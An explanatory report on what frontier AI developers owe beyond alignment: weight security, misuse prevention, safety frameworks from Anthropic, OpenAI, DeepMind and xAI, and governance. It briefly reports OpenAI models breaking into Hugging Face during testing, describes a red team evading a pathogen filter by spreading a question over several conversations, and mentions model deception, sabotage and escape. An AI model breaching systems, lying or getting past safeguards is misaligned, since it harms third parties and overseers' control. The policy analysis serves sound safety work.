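# What an AI developer must do beyond building a safe model: release, security, public preparation and sharing the gains

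## Why a well-behaved model is not enough

Frontier developers, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, train AI models at or near the highest current level of capability. Much AI safety research deals with alignment, the problem of getting a model to behave as its developer intends. Solving alignment would remove only one source of danger. A model that does what people ask can still do great damage if the wrong people use it, or if it changes an economy faster than governments can respond.

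The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) sorts the risks of general-purpose AI into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. Systemic risks come from the way AI changes behaviour, organisations and society. Misalignment is a kind of malfunction, but most of what a developer must do beyond alignment concerns malicious use and systemic risks.

Misuse occurs when someone sets out to do harm and the model helps them. Misalignment can cause harm without anyone intending it. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing, the German broadcaster DW reported. A developer can train a model against misalignment, but to stop misuse it also has to know who is using the model and for what purpose.

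### Five ways a working model can do harm

Careless release is the simplest way a well-behaved model can still lead to harm. Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and they encode its abilities. A company that keeps the weights on its own servers can filter requests, watch for abuse and cut off customers. A company that publishes them gives up nearly all of these protections, which is why *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) calls for a different margin of safety for such models. Safeguards can also be lost without anyone intending harm. A small business might download a well-behaved model and fine-tune it, or train it further, on its own ordinary data. Fine-tuning on common, benign datasets has weakened models' refusals of harmful requests, and the business may never notice the change.

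Customers can also misuse a model that never leaves the company's servers. Developers want their models to write code, translate and summarise documents, and spies need the same services. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. CyberScoop reports that one was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations. A separate Anthropic analysis drew on 832 accounts that the company had banned over a year for breaking its rules on cyber activity. These are only the cases that one company caught, and they don't show how much misuse it missed.

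If someone stole a model's weights, the developer would have no control over the stolen copy. The thief could remove its restrictions and spread the unrestricted version at scale, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed theft of this kind as of December 2025, so the concern rests on reasoning and near misses. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) described one near miss in *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*. Outsiders reportedly guessed the location of a model that Anthropic had billed as too dangerous to release, and gained access to it. They could use the model but did not get its weights, so Anthropic could still cut off their access. A rival can also copy some of a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. In September 2026, US agencies accused six Chinese companies of extracting capabilities from American models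 on an industrial scale, according to IBTimes UK's *US Names Six Chinese AI Firms Accused of Stealing Claude, GPT* (2026).

A well-behaved model can cause disruption even if no thief or spy ever gets hold of it. Suppose a model answers customers' calls accurately at a tenth of the cost, and every employer in a town that depends on call centres adopts it within a year. Even if every call goes well, the town's employment office and training colleges will face in one year a load they might have coped with over ten.

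A useful model can also leave most people with little. Bengio and colleagues report that more than half the population uses AI in some countries, while the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Usage is a rough measure of who gains, and it leaves out who owns the companies. Concentrated power is a harder problem than unequal wealth. An aligned model serves whoever controls it, so a company or government with sole control of a model far ahead of all others could use it for surveillance or to hack rivals, even if the model worked exactly as designed.

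### Thresholds, deployment and the risk that remains

A safeguard is any measure that lowers the chance or size of harm from a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) follows the International AI Safety Report in listing four layers of safeguards. Only one layer, training interventions, changes the model itself. The other three are deployment interventions, monitoring after deployment, and societal resilience.

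Developers match safeguards to what a model can do. A capability threshold is a specified level of ability, such as being able to give substantial help with making a biological weapon, that requires stronger safeguards. A company does not need to wait for proof that a model has crossed the threshold before adding them. According to Bengio and colleagues, several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices make such weapons. A developer publishes its thresholds and planned responses in a safety framework.

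Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. If filters stop 99 of every 100 attempts to get dangerous help and 10,000 people try, 100 succeed. The harm depends on what those people can do with the answers, since a hundred scam emails are a nuisance but a hundred workable plans for a pathogen could be a catastrophe. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a filter's success rate unless the developer also explains how many people will try and how much damage each successful attempt could do.

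External deployment gives people outside the company access to a model. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of it, often before the public can use it. *California SB 53 September 2025* (State of California, 2025), a statute on frontier models, defines "deploy" to cover only third-party access, but it still requires large developers to assess the catastrophic risk from their internal use and send the state summaries, normally every three months. The statute also defines a frontier developer as one that trains a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. A company can estimate that number before training starts, but computing power tracks ability only loosely, and the state's Department of Technology must reconsider the definition every year.

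The statute also defines catastrophe narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars in damage, and it must involve weapons, unsupervised crime or cyberattack by the model, or a model's escape from control. Neither mass unemployment nor a monopoly on the wealth that AI creates would qualify, so a developer could comply fully with the law without addressing either problem.

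### Where the list of tasks comes from

There is no single official list of an AI developer's duties beyond alignment. Three essays from 2023 and 2024, all by people in or close to the industry, describe most of these duties.

Holden Karnofsky (2023), in *What AI companies can do today to help*, started from the worry that a company might one day have to act against its own commercial interest. Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, disclosed that his wife worked at Anthropic and held equity in both Anthropic and OpenAI. His basic advice was to do alignment research, to build security well beyond ordinary commercial needs, which could take years, and to help set standards that commit developers to a specific response if a model shows a given ability. He also wanted fewer flashy demonstrations, arguing that hype draws in money and careless competitors while the protective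 work is still at an early stage.

Karnofsky's more unusual advice concerns hard decisions. Shareholders could sue an ordinary corporation for holding back a profitable but dangerous model, so he favoured legal forms, such as the public benefit corporation, that leave directors free to weigh other interests. He told companies to work out in advance when they would stop training stronger models, whom they would notify about a dangerous one, and when extremely costly security would be worthwhile. He also advised them to choose staff and investors who can live with such decisions, and to make commitments, though generally non-binding ones, because nobody can foresee the circumstances well enough. When a company presents a decision as good for humanity, Karnofsky asks whether a wish to sell more would also have justified it, and outsiders would do well to ask the same question.

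Sam Bowman, who led a technical safety research group at Anthropic, wrote *The Checklist* (2024) as a personal view of what his company, or one like it, would have to get done. He arranged the goals in three periods around "transformative AI", a system that could replace a human in any remote job, AI research included:

- **Preparation.** The best models fall short of transformative AI. Most of the work belongs here.
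- **Making the AI systems do our homework.** Models reach roughly human level and greatly speed up research, including research on safety.
- **Life after transformative AI.** Models are broadly superhuman and act in ways that people struggle to follow. Bowman left this list empty on purpose, since he expected the company to have made its most important decisions by then.

*My picture of the present in AI* estimated in 2026 that AI was making overall AI progress about 1.15 to 1.2 times as fast. That would have placed companies in the preparation period, though such figures quickly go out of date.

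Bowman's security goals get stricter as the stakes rise. Before transformative AI arrives, a company must be able to protect its model weights from all but the most sophisticated state attackers, and to show outsiders that it can. Afterwards, it must withstand attacks that the most advanced states treat as a top priority, even if that means cutting computers off from outside networks, which hampers its own researchers.

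Under societal resilience, he wanted companies to help governments strengthen defences beyond the company, such as the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure. No developer can be certain that it has its own risks under control, and the industry as a whole is very unlikely to keep them under control indefinitely. He added that even plainly beneficial products can destabilise a society, and that a company lacks the expertise, authority and legitimacy to deal with that alone.

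Preparing to pause means planning for a halt of unknown length. Bowman thought early planning could determine whether a company's finances and morale could recover from a halt. He also asked for more practical preparation, so that technical and logistical problems would not slow the company when it had to act.

Another item on Bowman's list is adjudicating safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a given use of a model is acceptably safe. He gave the final decision to Anthropic's board, the last of what risk managers call the three lines of defence. He expected the board to decide reasonably, but thought it would be harder to convince outsiders of that. He suggested that the company commit to deferring to independent bodies trusted so widely that any developer who avoided them would look suspicious. He called the need for such bodies the most urgent safety issue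 that Anthropic could not directly address. The company would have a conflict of interest if it set up its own judge.

In *What AI companies should do* (2024), Zach Stein-Perlman, an outside critic of the companies, recommended only steps that a responsible company should take even if its rivals do not. He argued that developers should test models for dangerous abilities before release and, once such abilities are plausible, serve the model from their own machines and watch for suspicious users. By the time AI can triple the pace of research, he wanted outside auditors to see the company's risk assessments and publish summaries with an overall estimate of the risk. He was less sure that preventing misuse and submitting to auditors were worthwhile, and a lone company that accepts an audit may change little.

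| Task | Karnofsky | Bowman | Stein-Perlman |
|---|---|---|---|
| Securing weights | Exceed commercial norms, start early | Build up to stopping the most advanced states | Be able to reach extreme security within about three months |
| Stopping work | Settle the conditions in advance | Prepare finances, morale and logistics | Plan for a pause (in a footnote) |
| Outside judgement | Standards and monitoring | Defer to trusted third parties | Auditors who publish summaries |
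| Limiting misuse | Doubts that content limits matter much | Monitoring and stress-tested safeguards | Testing, controlled access, monitoring |
| Preparing society | Doubts that society can adapt in time | Support governments and civil society | Inform policymakers |
| Sharing the gains | No item | No item | No item |

The agreement on security and stopping counts for less than three independent opinions would, since Stein-Perlman cites both of the other writers. The empty row on sharing the gains matters more. The closest any of them comes to the subject is a footnote where Stein-Perlman quotes Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, on offering AI's benefits to countries that back a coalition of democracies. In that proposal, the benefits are a bargaining tool. All three wrote mainly to prevent catastrophe, and Bowman said his essay leaned towards technical research, so anyone who wants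 guidance on distribution has to look elsewhere.

### The dispute over the final plan

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the safety organisation Redwood Research, replied to Bowman that a company needs a clear exit plan, and that deferring to governments once models become superhuman is not one. Unless the company describes the end state, he argued, nobody can judge whether that state is acceptable or whether the earlier steps lead to it. Governments will also probably turn to the people now writing such plans when they need one themselves. Greenblatt read Bowman's proposal as "perfectly solve alignment, then hand over", and he saw few promising lines of research for solving alignment perfectly. He feared that a government given the technology without a plan would by default build far stronger systems as fast as it could.

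Greenblatt instead proposes building AI systems about as capable as the best human experts and trustworthy enough for people to defer to them on hard questions, then delaying anything much stronger, perhaps for five years or more. The delay would depend on the US government and its allies, and AI labour would make it easier to enforce, for example by improving satellite tracking of data centres. Stein-Perlman adopted much the same plan. Another commenter doubted that the US government could or would enforce a worldwide halt, and Greenblatt conceded that he saw no plausible route without at least some government involvement.

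Bowman had given his reason for the handover in the essay. If a company still holds the major decisions at that stage, he wrote, it should help place them with institutions that have "the democratic legitimacy, and the wisdom" to make them well, including institutions that do not exist yet. This is a serious reason, because nobody elected an AI company to settle the future of a society. But it addresses who should decide, and Greenblatt was asking what they should do. Greenblatt's own plan also relies on governments, and a company can bring a worked-out proposal to an elected government without taking the decision away from it.

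Wisdom is harder to supply than legitimacy. Wei Dai, another commenter, objected that Bowman did not explain how such institutions would become capable of the task, or why anyone should expect the people who steer an aligned model to steer it well. In 2025, Bowman wrote on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog that researchers were unlikely to solve alignment adequately in time, and even less likely to know they had, although he still expected that muddling through could work. If he is right, a government might inherit an unsolved problem and would have even more need of a plan.

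The tasks arise in a rough order over a model's life, well before any such handover. The company writes its commitments and gives particular people the authority to enforce them. It secures the weights as soon as they exist and prepares early for the possibility that it will have to stop. Then it decides whether and how to release the model. After release, it limits misuse and gives defenders time to repair weaknesses before other developers offer the same abilities. Preparing workers and public institutions and sharing the gains take longest, so both have to begin well before release. The company answers to governments and independent reviewers throughout.

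## Writing commitments that can be carried out

In a safety framework, a company turns general worries about future models into promises its staff can act on. Anthropic published the first one, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Eleven other companies have since followed, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an assessment by Williams and Freund on the blog of the research organisation GovAI. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require such frameworks but leave most of the content to the companies.

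Writing a framework takes five steps. The company names a threat, sets a capability threshold for it, and chooses tests to show how close a model is to that threshold. It then states which safeguards it must have in place at that level, and what it will do if they are not ready. Companies disagree most about the last step, because keeping that promise can mean giving up a product.

### One threshold from start to finish

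Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July 2026, and Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. The first row of its table covers "non-novel" chemical and biological weapons, those that people already know how to make. The threat is that someone without specialist training builds one with a model's help. A separate row covers new kinds of weapon, where the worry is that a model helps a well-funded team that would otherwise have to recruit one of a few hundred leading specialists.

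A model crosses the non-novel threshold when it can "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain such a weapon and deploy it, with serious potential for catastrophic damage. Under this wording, explaining to a student how a toxin works is not enough, and neither is saving a professional virologist time. But Anthropic puts no number on "significantly", so someone has to judge whether the help a model gives meets the threshold.

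The row does not name any tests. Anthropic's first policy specified them in advance, but in October 2024 the company began asking its staff to make a positive case that each model was still far enough from the threshold, because its best tests were changing too often for the board to approve each one beforehand. Anthropic (2026), explaining a later rewrite of the policy, reported that its models pass most of the quick biology tests, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. Passing them also does not prove that a novice could succeed in a laboratory. The company supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models had appeared by the time such studies finished. Anthropic had already applied the stronger safeguards in May 2025 as a precaution.

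Anthropic calls those safeguards ASL-3, for AI Safety Level 3. They include classifiers, separate models that screen requests and answers for dangerous content, and the company promises to keep them at least as robust as the first version. Vetted users can get exemptions. Staff and paid outsiders keep looking for jailbreaks, and security controls protect the weights. Next to this plan, the policy has a column of recommendations for the whole industry, where Anthropic asks every frontier developer for "a strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe by using the product or stealing the weights.

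Until February 2026, the policy required Anthropic to stop if safeguards were missing. Version 3.4 has no such rule for this row. Anthropic expects to meet its own recommendation continuously but does not guarantee it, because attackers keep adapting. The company publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and it must track and report any departure from the practices described in the latest one. It must therefore explain a shortfall to the public, but it does not have to withdraw the model.

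### How firmly a promise binds

Anthropic's policy from 2023 to 2025 was a fixed if-then rule. If a model reached a certain level of ability, the company had to have the matching safeguards in place before training or releasing it. Holden Karnofsky, who had helped the evaluation group METR develop the idea of such policies, joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025 and led the rewrite of the policy. The old rule changed what people inside the company did. Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026) credits it with a level of resistance to jailbreaks that Anthropic would not otherwise have achieved.

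Karnofsky's account of how this worked is mostly about getting colleagues to cooperate. Engineers had to build the classifiers into live systems and keep their running costs low. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests were blocked, decide on exemptions, and make sure that partners who sold access to the models ran the same classifiers. Most of these people had other priorities, and a public promise backed by the leadership gave them a reason to help. This is an insider's recollection, but Karnofsky had little motive to exaggerate the benefits of a rule he was arguing to replace.

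OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels. A model has High capability if it could significantly increase existing risks of severe harm, which OpenAI defines as harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or that costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. It has Critical capability if it could create a qualitatively new kind of threat with no ready precedent. In biology, a model reaches High if it can give a novice meaningful help to make a known threat, a threshold much like the one in Anthropic's row, and Critical if it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new one. OpenAI promises adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and during development too for a Critical model, because such a model could do harm before any customer had access to it. OpenAI says it will halt further development of a model that reaches Critical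 until it has worked out what safeguards would meet the Critical standard.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, in its September 2025 version, defines Critical Capability Levels. Despite the shared word, the lowest of these levels for weapons is closer to OpenAI's High than to its Critical. DeepMind recommends a degree of security for each level, using a scale from the research organisation RAND that runs from SL1, against amateurs, to SL5, against the top-priority operations of the most capable states. A model that gives serious help with weapons of mass destruction calls for about SL2, and one that could fully automate AI research calls for about SL4. DeepMind addresses these recommendations to the whole field, reasoning that strict security at one company achieves much less if the others do not follow. The framework is firmer about release, requiring a governance body inside the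 company to accept a safety case before a model at one of these levels becomes generally available.

Elon Musk's company xAI set numerical limits in its Risk Management Framework of August 2025. A model had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted queries before deployment, and to give dishonest answers less than half the time on MASK, a test of whether models lie under pressure. Anyone with the same questions can check whether a model meets such limits. But the limits cover only what the tests measure, and a model that refuses every plainly worded question about nerve agents may still answer a disguised one.

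Since February 2026, Anthropic has also published a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of dated safety goals. The company publicly grades its progress toward them and calls them goals rather than hard commitments.

| Promise | What triggers it | What the company owes | If the company falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's if-then rule, 2023–2025 | A capability threshold | The matching set of safeguards | It pauses training and release |
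| OpenAI's framework, 2025 | High or Critical capability | Safeguards before release; at Critical, during development too | It does not release; at Critical, it halts development |
| Google DeepMind's framework, 2025 | A Critical Capability Level | A safety case, plus recommended security | It withholds general release; no fixed result for security |
| xAI's framework, 2025 | A planned deployment | Test scores under set limits | It does not deploy |
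| Anthropic's Roadmap, 2026 | A date | A described piece of safety work | It explains itself publicly |

### Four ways to get a commitment wrong

In *The Checklist*, Sam Bowman warned that a company can make its commitments too lax, too strict, too vague or too detailed. A lax commitment leaves unacceptable risks in place. One example seems to be an honesty limit that allows a model to lie 49 times in 100, at least if people rely on that model for important work.

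A commitment that is too strict triggers a pause that the danger clearly does not justify, and the company loses money and credibility for nothing. Long before any pause, it can also distort the assessment that is supposed to trigger one. Karnofsky says that under Anthropic's old policy, declaring that a model had crossed one of the higher thresholds would have forced the company to slow down or stop, so there was "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that it had not. He felt that pressure himself, though he does not think the company made unreasonable calls.

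Vague commitments earn less trust, and they can confuse the people who have to carry them out. According to Karnofsky, some Anthropic employees believed that ASL-3 security had to stop a technically sophisticated colleague with authorised access from stealing the weights, while others were aiming lower. Anthropic settled the matter on 14 May 2025, the same month it put ASL-3 into effect, by excluding sophisticated insiders from the threats the standard covers. The company argued that the main danger at that level came from large numbers of users finding a jailbreak, and that few employees were in a position to steal a model. The argument is reasonable, but a company that narrows a standard just as it takes effect should expect people to doubt its motive.

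Writing too much detail into a policy too early commits a company to busywork. The 2023 policy required a full round of tests every three months. In its first-year review, Anthropic disclosed that it had finished one round three days late and that some of its tests had omitted basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. In one area, it had not designed its tests to establish the sixfold safety margin mentioned in the policy, because nobody could yet estimate such a margin with confidence. It judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. Anthropic then lengthened the interval to six months, explaining that the shorter one had pushed teams to run tests often rather than well.

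Bowman also proposed the LeCun Test, named after Yann LeCun, an AI scientist known for dismissing fears about advanced AI. In this test, another company adopts the policy word for word as binding and has someone who thinks such fears are mostly nonsense carry it out. If the policy is well written, that company will still behave safely, or at least any failure will be obvious and someone will have to answer for it.

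Anthropic's request for "a strong argument" does badly on this test. The sceptic in charge would sincerely believe the risk is small, so a few pages of reassurance would seem strong enough. Under version 3.4, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee who runs the policy, make the final judgement, and at the imagined company both might be sceptics. Publication helps somewhat, because the company would have to print its reasoning in a Risk Report, where outsiders could see how weak it was, but the model could stay on sale while they complained. The promise about classifiers does better, because the sceptic would have to run filters at least as robust as a known earlier version, and outside researchers could check this by attacking them.

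Anthropic acknowledges that one developer's idea of a good risk assessment may differ greatly from another's, and that it would probably be best for third parties to decide which arguments are adequate.

### The 2026 rewrite

On 24 February 2026, Anthropic replaced its if-then rule with version 3.0 of the policy. Its main justification was a collective-action problem, in which a step that would help if everyone took it may do little good, or even harm, if only one party does. The danger to society depends on all frontier developers together. Anthropic argued that if one developer stops to build safeguards while the rest carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace and the careful company loses its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this had not yet happened, but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

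Anthropic also had practical reasons. Its tests were ambiguous, so it could not show governments that the danger was high, and American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. It also could not meet the highest safeguards. RAND considered SL5 "currently not possible" and expected any company to need help from national security agencies to reach it. Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but it thought this would undermine the policy's purpose.

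The largest change was that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause by itself if it could not keep risks acceptable. It kept ASL-3, but it now recommends SL4 security, which is meant to stop theft by most state attackers, to the whole industry without promising to meet it alone. Its recommendations can go well beyond its own plans. In the row on new biological and chemical weapons, Anthropic thinks a developer at that threshold would probably need roughly SL4 security, but it plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more kinds of use and to give policymakers recommendations for detecting and responding to the most likely threats.

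Williams and Freund also found smaller losses. Anthropic dropped the threshold for models that could do the work of an entry-level researcher, at which it had promised to produce an "affirmative case" that it had reduced the risks to acceptable levels. It also removed radiological and nuclear risks and references to cyber operations from the policy, without giving a reason in the new text.

Critics accused Anthropic of breaking its word. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz listed the promise not to go ahead when doing so would be dangerous among the abandoned commitments. He argued in a second post that many people had relied on such promises in making important decisions. One commenter on Karnofsky's LessWrong forum post, for example, said Anthropic employees had told them that the scaling policy was an explicit commitment and that people should hold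 the company to it, whatever vague assurances it might have given about not advancing AI capabilities.

Karnofsky replies that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that the text always made an exception for rivals who did not take similar precautions. This is true, but Williams and Freund traced how the exception grew. In 2023 it covered only an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version, from 2024, let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass the same threshold without equivalent ones. The exception was in a footnote, while the company described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate protection. Karnofsky concedes that readers could easily take this as a promise to pause even if rivals did not, and that Anthropic is responsible for that impression.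 Anthropic followed its text, but many people had relied on a firmer commitment. A company can avoid this dispute by stating its exceptions as prominently as its promises.

Karnofsky's strongest argument on the merits is the timetable. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the higher thresholds within two years. He saw no way to protect the weights against state attackers by then without halting, possibly for years, or restricting use so much that it would amount to a halt. He doubts that one company halting alone would make governments take the danger seriously, because the company couldn't prove that the danger was high and would seem to be raising a false alarm. He also rejects the comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides would gain from mutual restraint, because he believes some companies close behind the leaders would treat a pause as an opportunity.

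Mowshowitz's most practical objection is that the new policy sets no condition a model must meet before release. He wrote of its promise of a strong argument, "They decide what is a good argument." He also worried that a company with no duty to pause would stop maintaining the ability to do so.

Williams and Freund disliked the rewrite at first and then warmed to it. They already thought a pause was unlikely. They argued that a company that maintains a promise it won't honour, and then uses an exception to escape it, has a strong incentive to pretend that it adds little to the risk. They preferred that the company retreat openly and produce Risk Reports that also cover important internal models. They still feared that other companies would copy the retreat without the added openness, and they recognised that Anthropic would mostly be assessing itself.

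They also listed promises that Anthropic could have made regardless of its rivals, such as minimum staffing for its safety goals, or a board vote before it deploys any model above a certain level of ability. The company's case has a serious gap here. The collective-action argument explains why a firm might refuse to promise a halt of several years while others race ahead, but not why it would refuse a promise that would burden it little and that rivals could hardly exploit.

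### Promises that depend on rivals

An appendix to version 3.4 covers competitors. It defines a "highly capable" model as one that can automate or dramatically speed up AI research. If Anthropic has, or is about to have, such a model and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon match it, Anthropic will delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that it has contained catastrophic risk, or until it believes it has lost its lead. If every competitor with such a model can make a strong case for safety, Anthropic will match or exceed their precautions, and delay if it has to. If one competitor adopts a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to catch up, but won't necessarily delay.

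Mowshowitz noticed that the appendix omits the case he considers most likely, in which Anthropic has a strong competitor with worse safeguards and no significant lead. The company makes no specific promise for that case, although it says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances. According to Williams and Freund, the old policy started with high safeguards that the company could lower if rivals did not keep up, while the new one starts with lower safeguards that rise if rivals do better or fall far behind.

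OpenAI's 2025 framework works more like Anthropic's old policy. If another developer releases a High or Critical system without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may reduce its own required safeguards. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, judge that the reduction would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the reduction. It also promises to keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

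This clause rests on the same reasoning as Anthropic's, which is persuasive for some threats and weak for others. If anyone can get dangerous biological advice from a rival's unguarded model, a strict filter at OpenAI prevents less harm, because a determined user will use the rival's model instead. But a rival's carelessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model less likely to sabotage its developers' work. Even for misuse, a promise to stay more careful than the rival guarantees little if the rival's standards are low. If several developers had such clauses, each could keep its promise by being only slightly more careful than the least careful one. The public announcement therefore matters a great deal, because governments would learn from it that voluntary standards were slipping.

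Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, expects competition to also encourage responsible practices. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he describes asking new recruits who chose Anthropic because of a particular responsible practice to tell the companies they had turned down why. Once a few have done this, he writes, other companies become much more interested in the practice. Such pressure can spread a cheap or popular safeguard, but it would have to be far stronger to make a company give up a year of sales.

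### Grading the public goals

Anthropic's Roadmap replaces the old threat of a pause with public goals. Karnofsky argues that a goal within reach gets more effort than one nobody expects to meet, just as a runner might aim for a personal best rather than a world record. He thinks the old rule got most of its force from the risk of embarrassment, which public goals can also create. Anthropic keeps an archive of former goals with their original wording, dates and stated confidence, so outsiders can check how the goals were graded.

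Some of the grades look deserved. In February 2026 Anthropic had "moderate confidence" that by January 2027 it could find jailbreaks in its own biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the participants in its paid bounty programme. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that the company met this goal early. Its automated system faced the same 8 questions as the human attackers on each of 3 generations of filters, winning 23 of the 24 contests and tying the other. The system took one or two days, while the bounties had taken weeks or months.

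Other grades are more generous. One security goal was to build a small prototype of the company's work under extreme protection, including isolated networks and equally strong physical security. Anthropic moved the first deadline from May to September 2026 to put the resources into broader security improvements. It then said it had "broadly achieved" the substance of the goal, though it had not focused on the physical part. It also retired a goal on keeping its model, Claude, in line with its published principles. It had met much of this goal, but it had tested its own alignment arguments less extensively than planned, and it stopped routine checks of its training data after they turned up nothing new. The company disclosed all of this itself, which counts in its favour, but readers have to compare the old wording with the new to see which parts of a "broadly achieved" goal were not met.

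Anthropic's threshold for automated research was harder to apply. The company counts it as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if it observes or expects a doubling in the speed of AI progress, plausibly because of automation. Doubling means two years of progress in one. If computing power and algorithmic efficiency each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold, and a year at double speed would bring an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). In July 2026 the company added that a steady pace would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI's help, because the threshold is meant to detect the start of runaway self-improvement. It admitted that the idea had "proven difficult to operationalize".

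On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met this threshold. According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, it based the finding on the models it expects and its overall rate of progress, and did not think its newest released model had met it. In its Roadmap, Anthropic (2026) had called such abilities plausible as soon as early 2027 and had expected to achieve most of its goals by then. At the time of the finding, it had completed its policy roadmap, its jailbreak-finding system and, by its own account, most of the security prototypes. Its automated investigations of attacks and its central monitoring of AI development were not due until January, and it had retired the alignment goal three weeks earlier. Under the old policy, such a finding could have forced a halt. Anthropic was able to make this one early, based on a forecast,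 which somewhat supports Karnofsky's view that companies assess risk more honestly when the answer does not automatically stop their work.

Later that month, Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reported on 30 November in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Amodei presents the company's recent steps as voluntary, and he still rejects a general pause in AI development. A company can evidently slow its releases without a rule that forces it to. But Anthropic can also reverse its decision at its own discretion, and it has published no condition that would let customers, rivals and governments predict when it will.

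## Giving people the authority to enforce the commitments

At both Anthropic and OpenAI, the chief executive has a large say in whether a model's safeguards are good enough. The same person is responsible for revenue and usually wants the model released. For a safety framework to be followed in launch week, someone else has to be able to see the evidence and refuse to sign off, and someone above the chief executive has to hear about the refusal.

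### Three lines of defence

Banks and other regulated firms organise this work in three lines of defence. The people who create a risk also manage it day to day, and a separate group challenges them. Internal auditors, who do neither job, check both groups and report to the board.

At an AI developer, product and research teams create the risk and manage it, together with the safety staff who train refusals and build filters. Compliance staff and red teams, who attack a model to find its weaknesses, do the challenging. They usually work under an officer who runs the safety framework. Each group needs its own powers for the division to work:

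| Group | Signs | May see | Reports to | Can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product, research and safety teams | A statement of what the model can do and how well its safeguards work | Everything about their own model | The head of research or product | Their own launch, by not signing |
| Compliance and red teams | An opinion on whether the residual risk is acceptable | The model with and without safeguards, all test results, records of misuse | An executive outside product, with a direct route to the board | A launch, unless the chief executive overrides them in writing |
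| Internal audit | A finding on whether the other groups did what they reported | All records and staff, executives included | A committee of the board | Nothing directly |
| The board | The audit plan, and acceptance of the gravest risks | Anything it asks for | Whoever elects it | Any launch, and the chief executive's employment |

Suppose a company plans to launch a model with a new filter for questions about pathogens. The builders sign a statement that the filter stops 99% of test attacks. The red team then gets past it by spreading one question over several conversations, so the compliance officer refuses to sign, but the chief executive overrides the refusal in writing and launches the model. Three months later, an auditor discovers that the red team got only two of its ten scheduled days and that nobody sent the override to the board. The auditor cannot withdraw the model, but the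 board can, and it now knows that its executives withheld the override.

### Who decides at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) assigns the role of challenger to a Safety Advisory Group of company leaders. For each release under the framework, the group reviews a report on the model's abilities and another on its safeguards. It can recommend release, ask for more testing, or find the safeguards inadequate and propose better ones or a narrower launch. The group also decides whether the framework covers a model when that is unclear, and a model that isn't covered doesn't go through this process.

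But the group cannot hold up a launch. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, appoints its members for one-year terms, chooses its chair and makes the final decision, including any decision to accept residual risk. A member who objects too often may not be reappointed. Leadership can also decide without the group, which OpenAI says has no ability to "filibuster". The board's Safety and Security Committee can demand reports and review decisions, and the board can reverse them, but the framework does not require either to approve a launch beforehand. It also does not require OpenAI to tell the public when leadership has overruled the group. Employees can ask for a summary of the group's recommendation, so an override would be hard to hide from them.

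Anthropic gives its Responsible Scaling Officer more authority. Under version 3.4 of the company's policy, the officer approves relevant training and release decisions, reviews major contracts, interprets the policy's wording and ensures it has enough resources. In-house experts draft each Risk Report, colleagues criticise it, and the chief executive and the officer then decide together whether the assessment is adequate. A joint decision ought to give the officer a veto, but the policy has no rule to settle a disagreement between them or to protect the officer from dismissal.

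The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust normally learn of the decision afterwards. The trust is a body of outsiders, meant to have no financial interest in Anthropic, that elects most of the company's directors. Both bodies must approve a Risk Report if Anthropic's case for going ahead depends heavily on marginal risk, the argument that its models add little to the danger rivals already create. A veto makes sense here because a company in a race will find that argument very tempting. But the officer interprets the policy, and so would presumably decide whether the argument had played a "major role".

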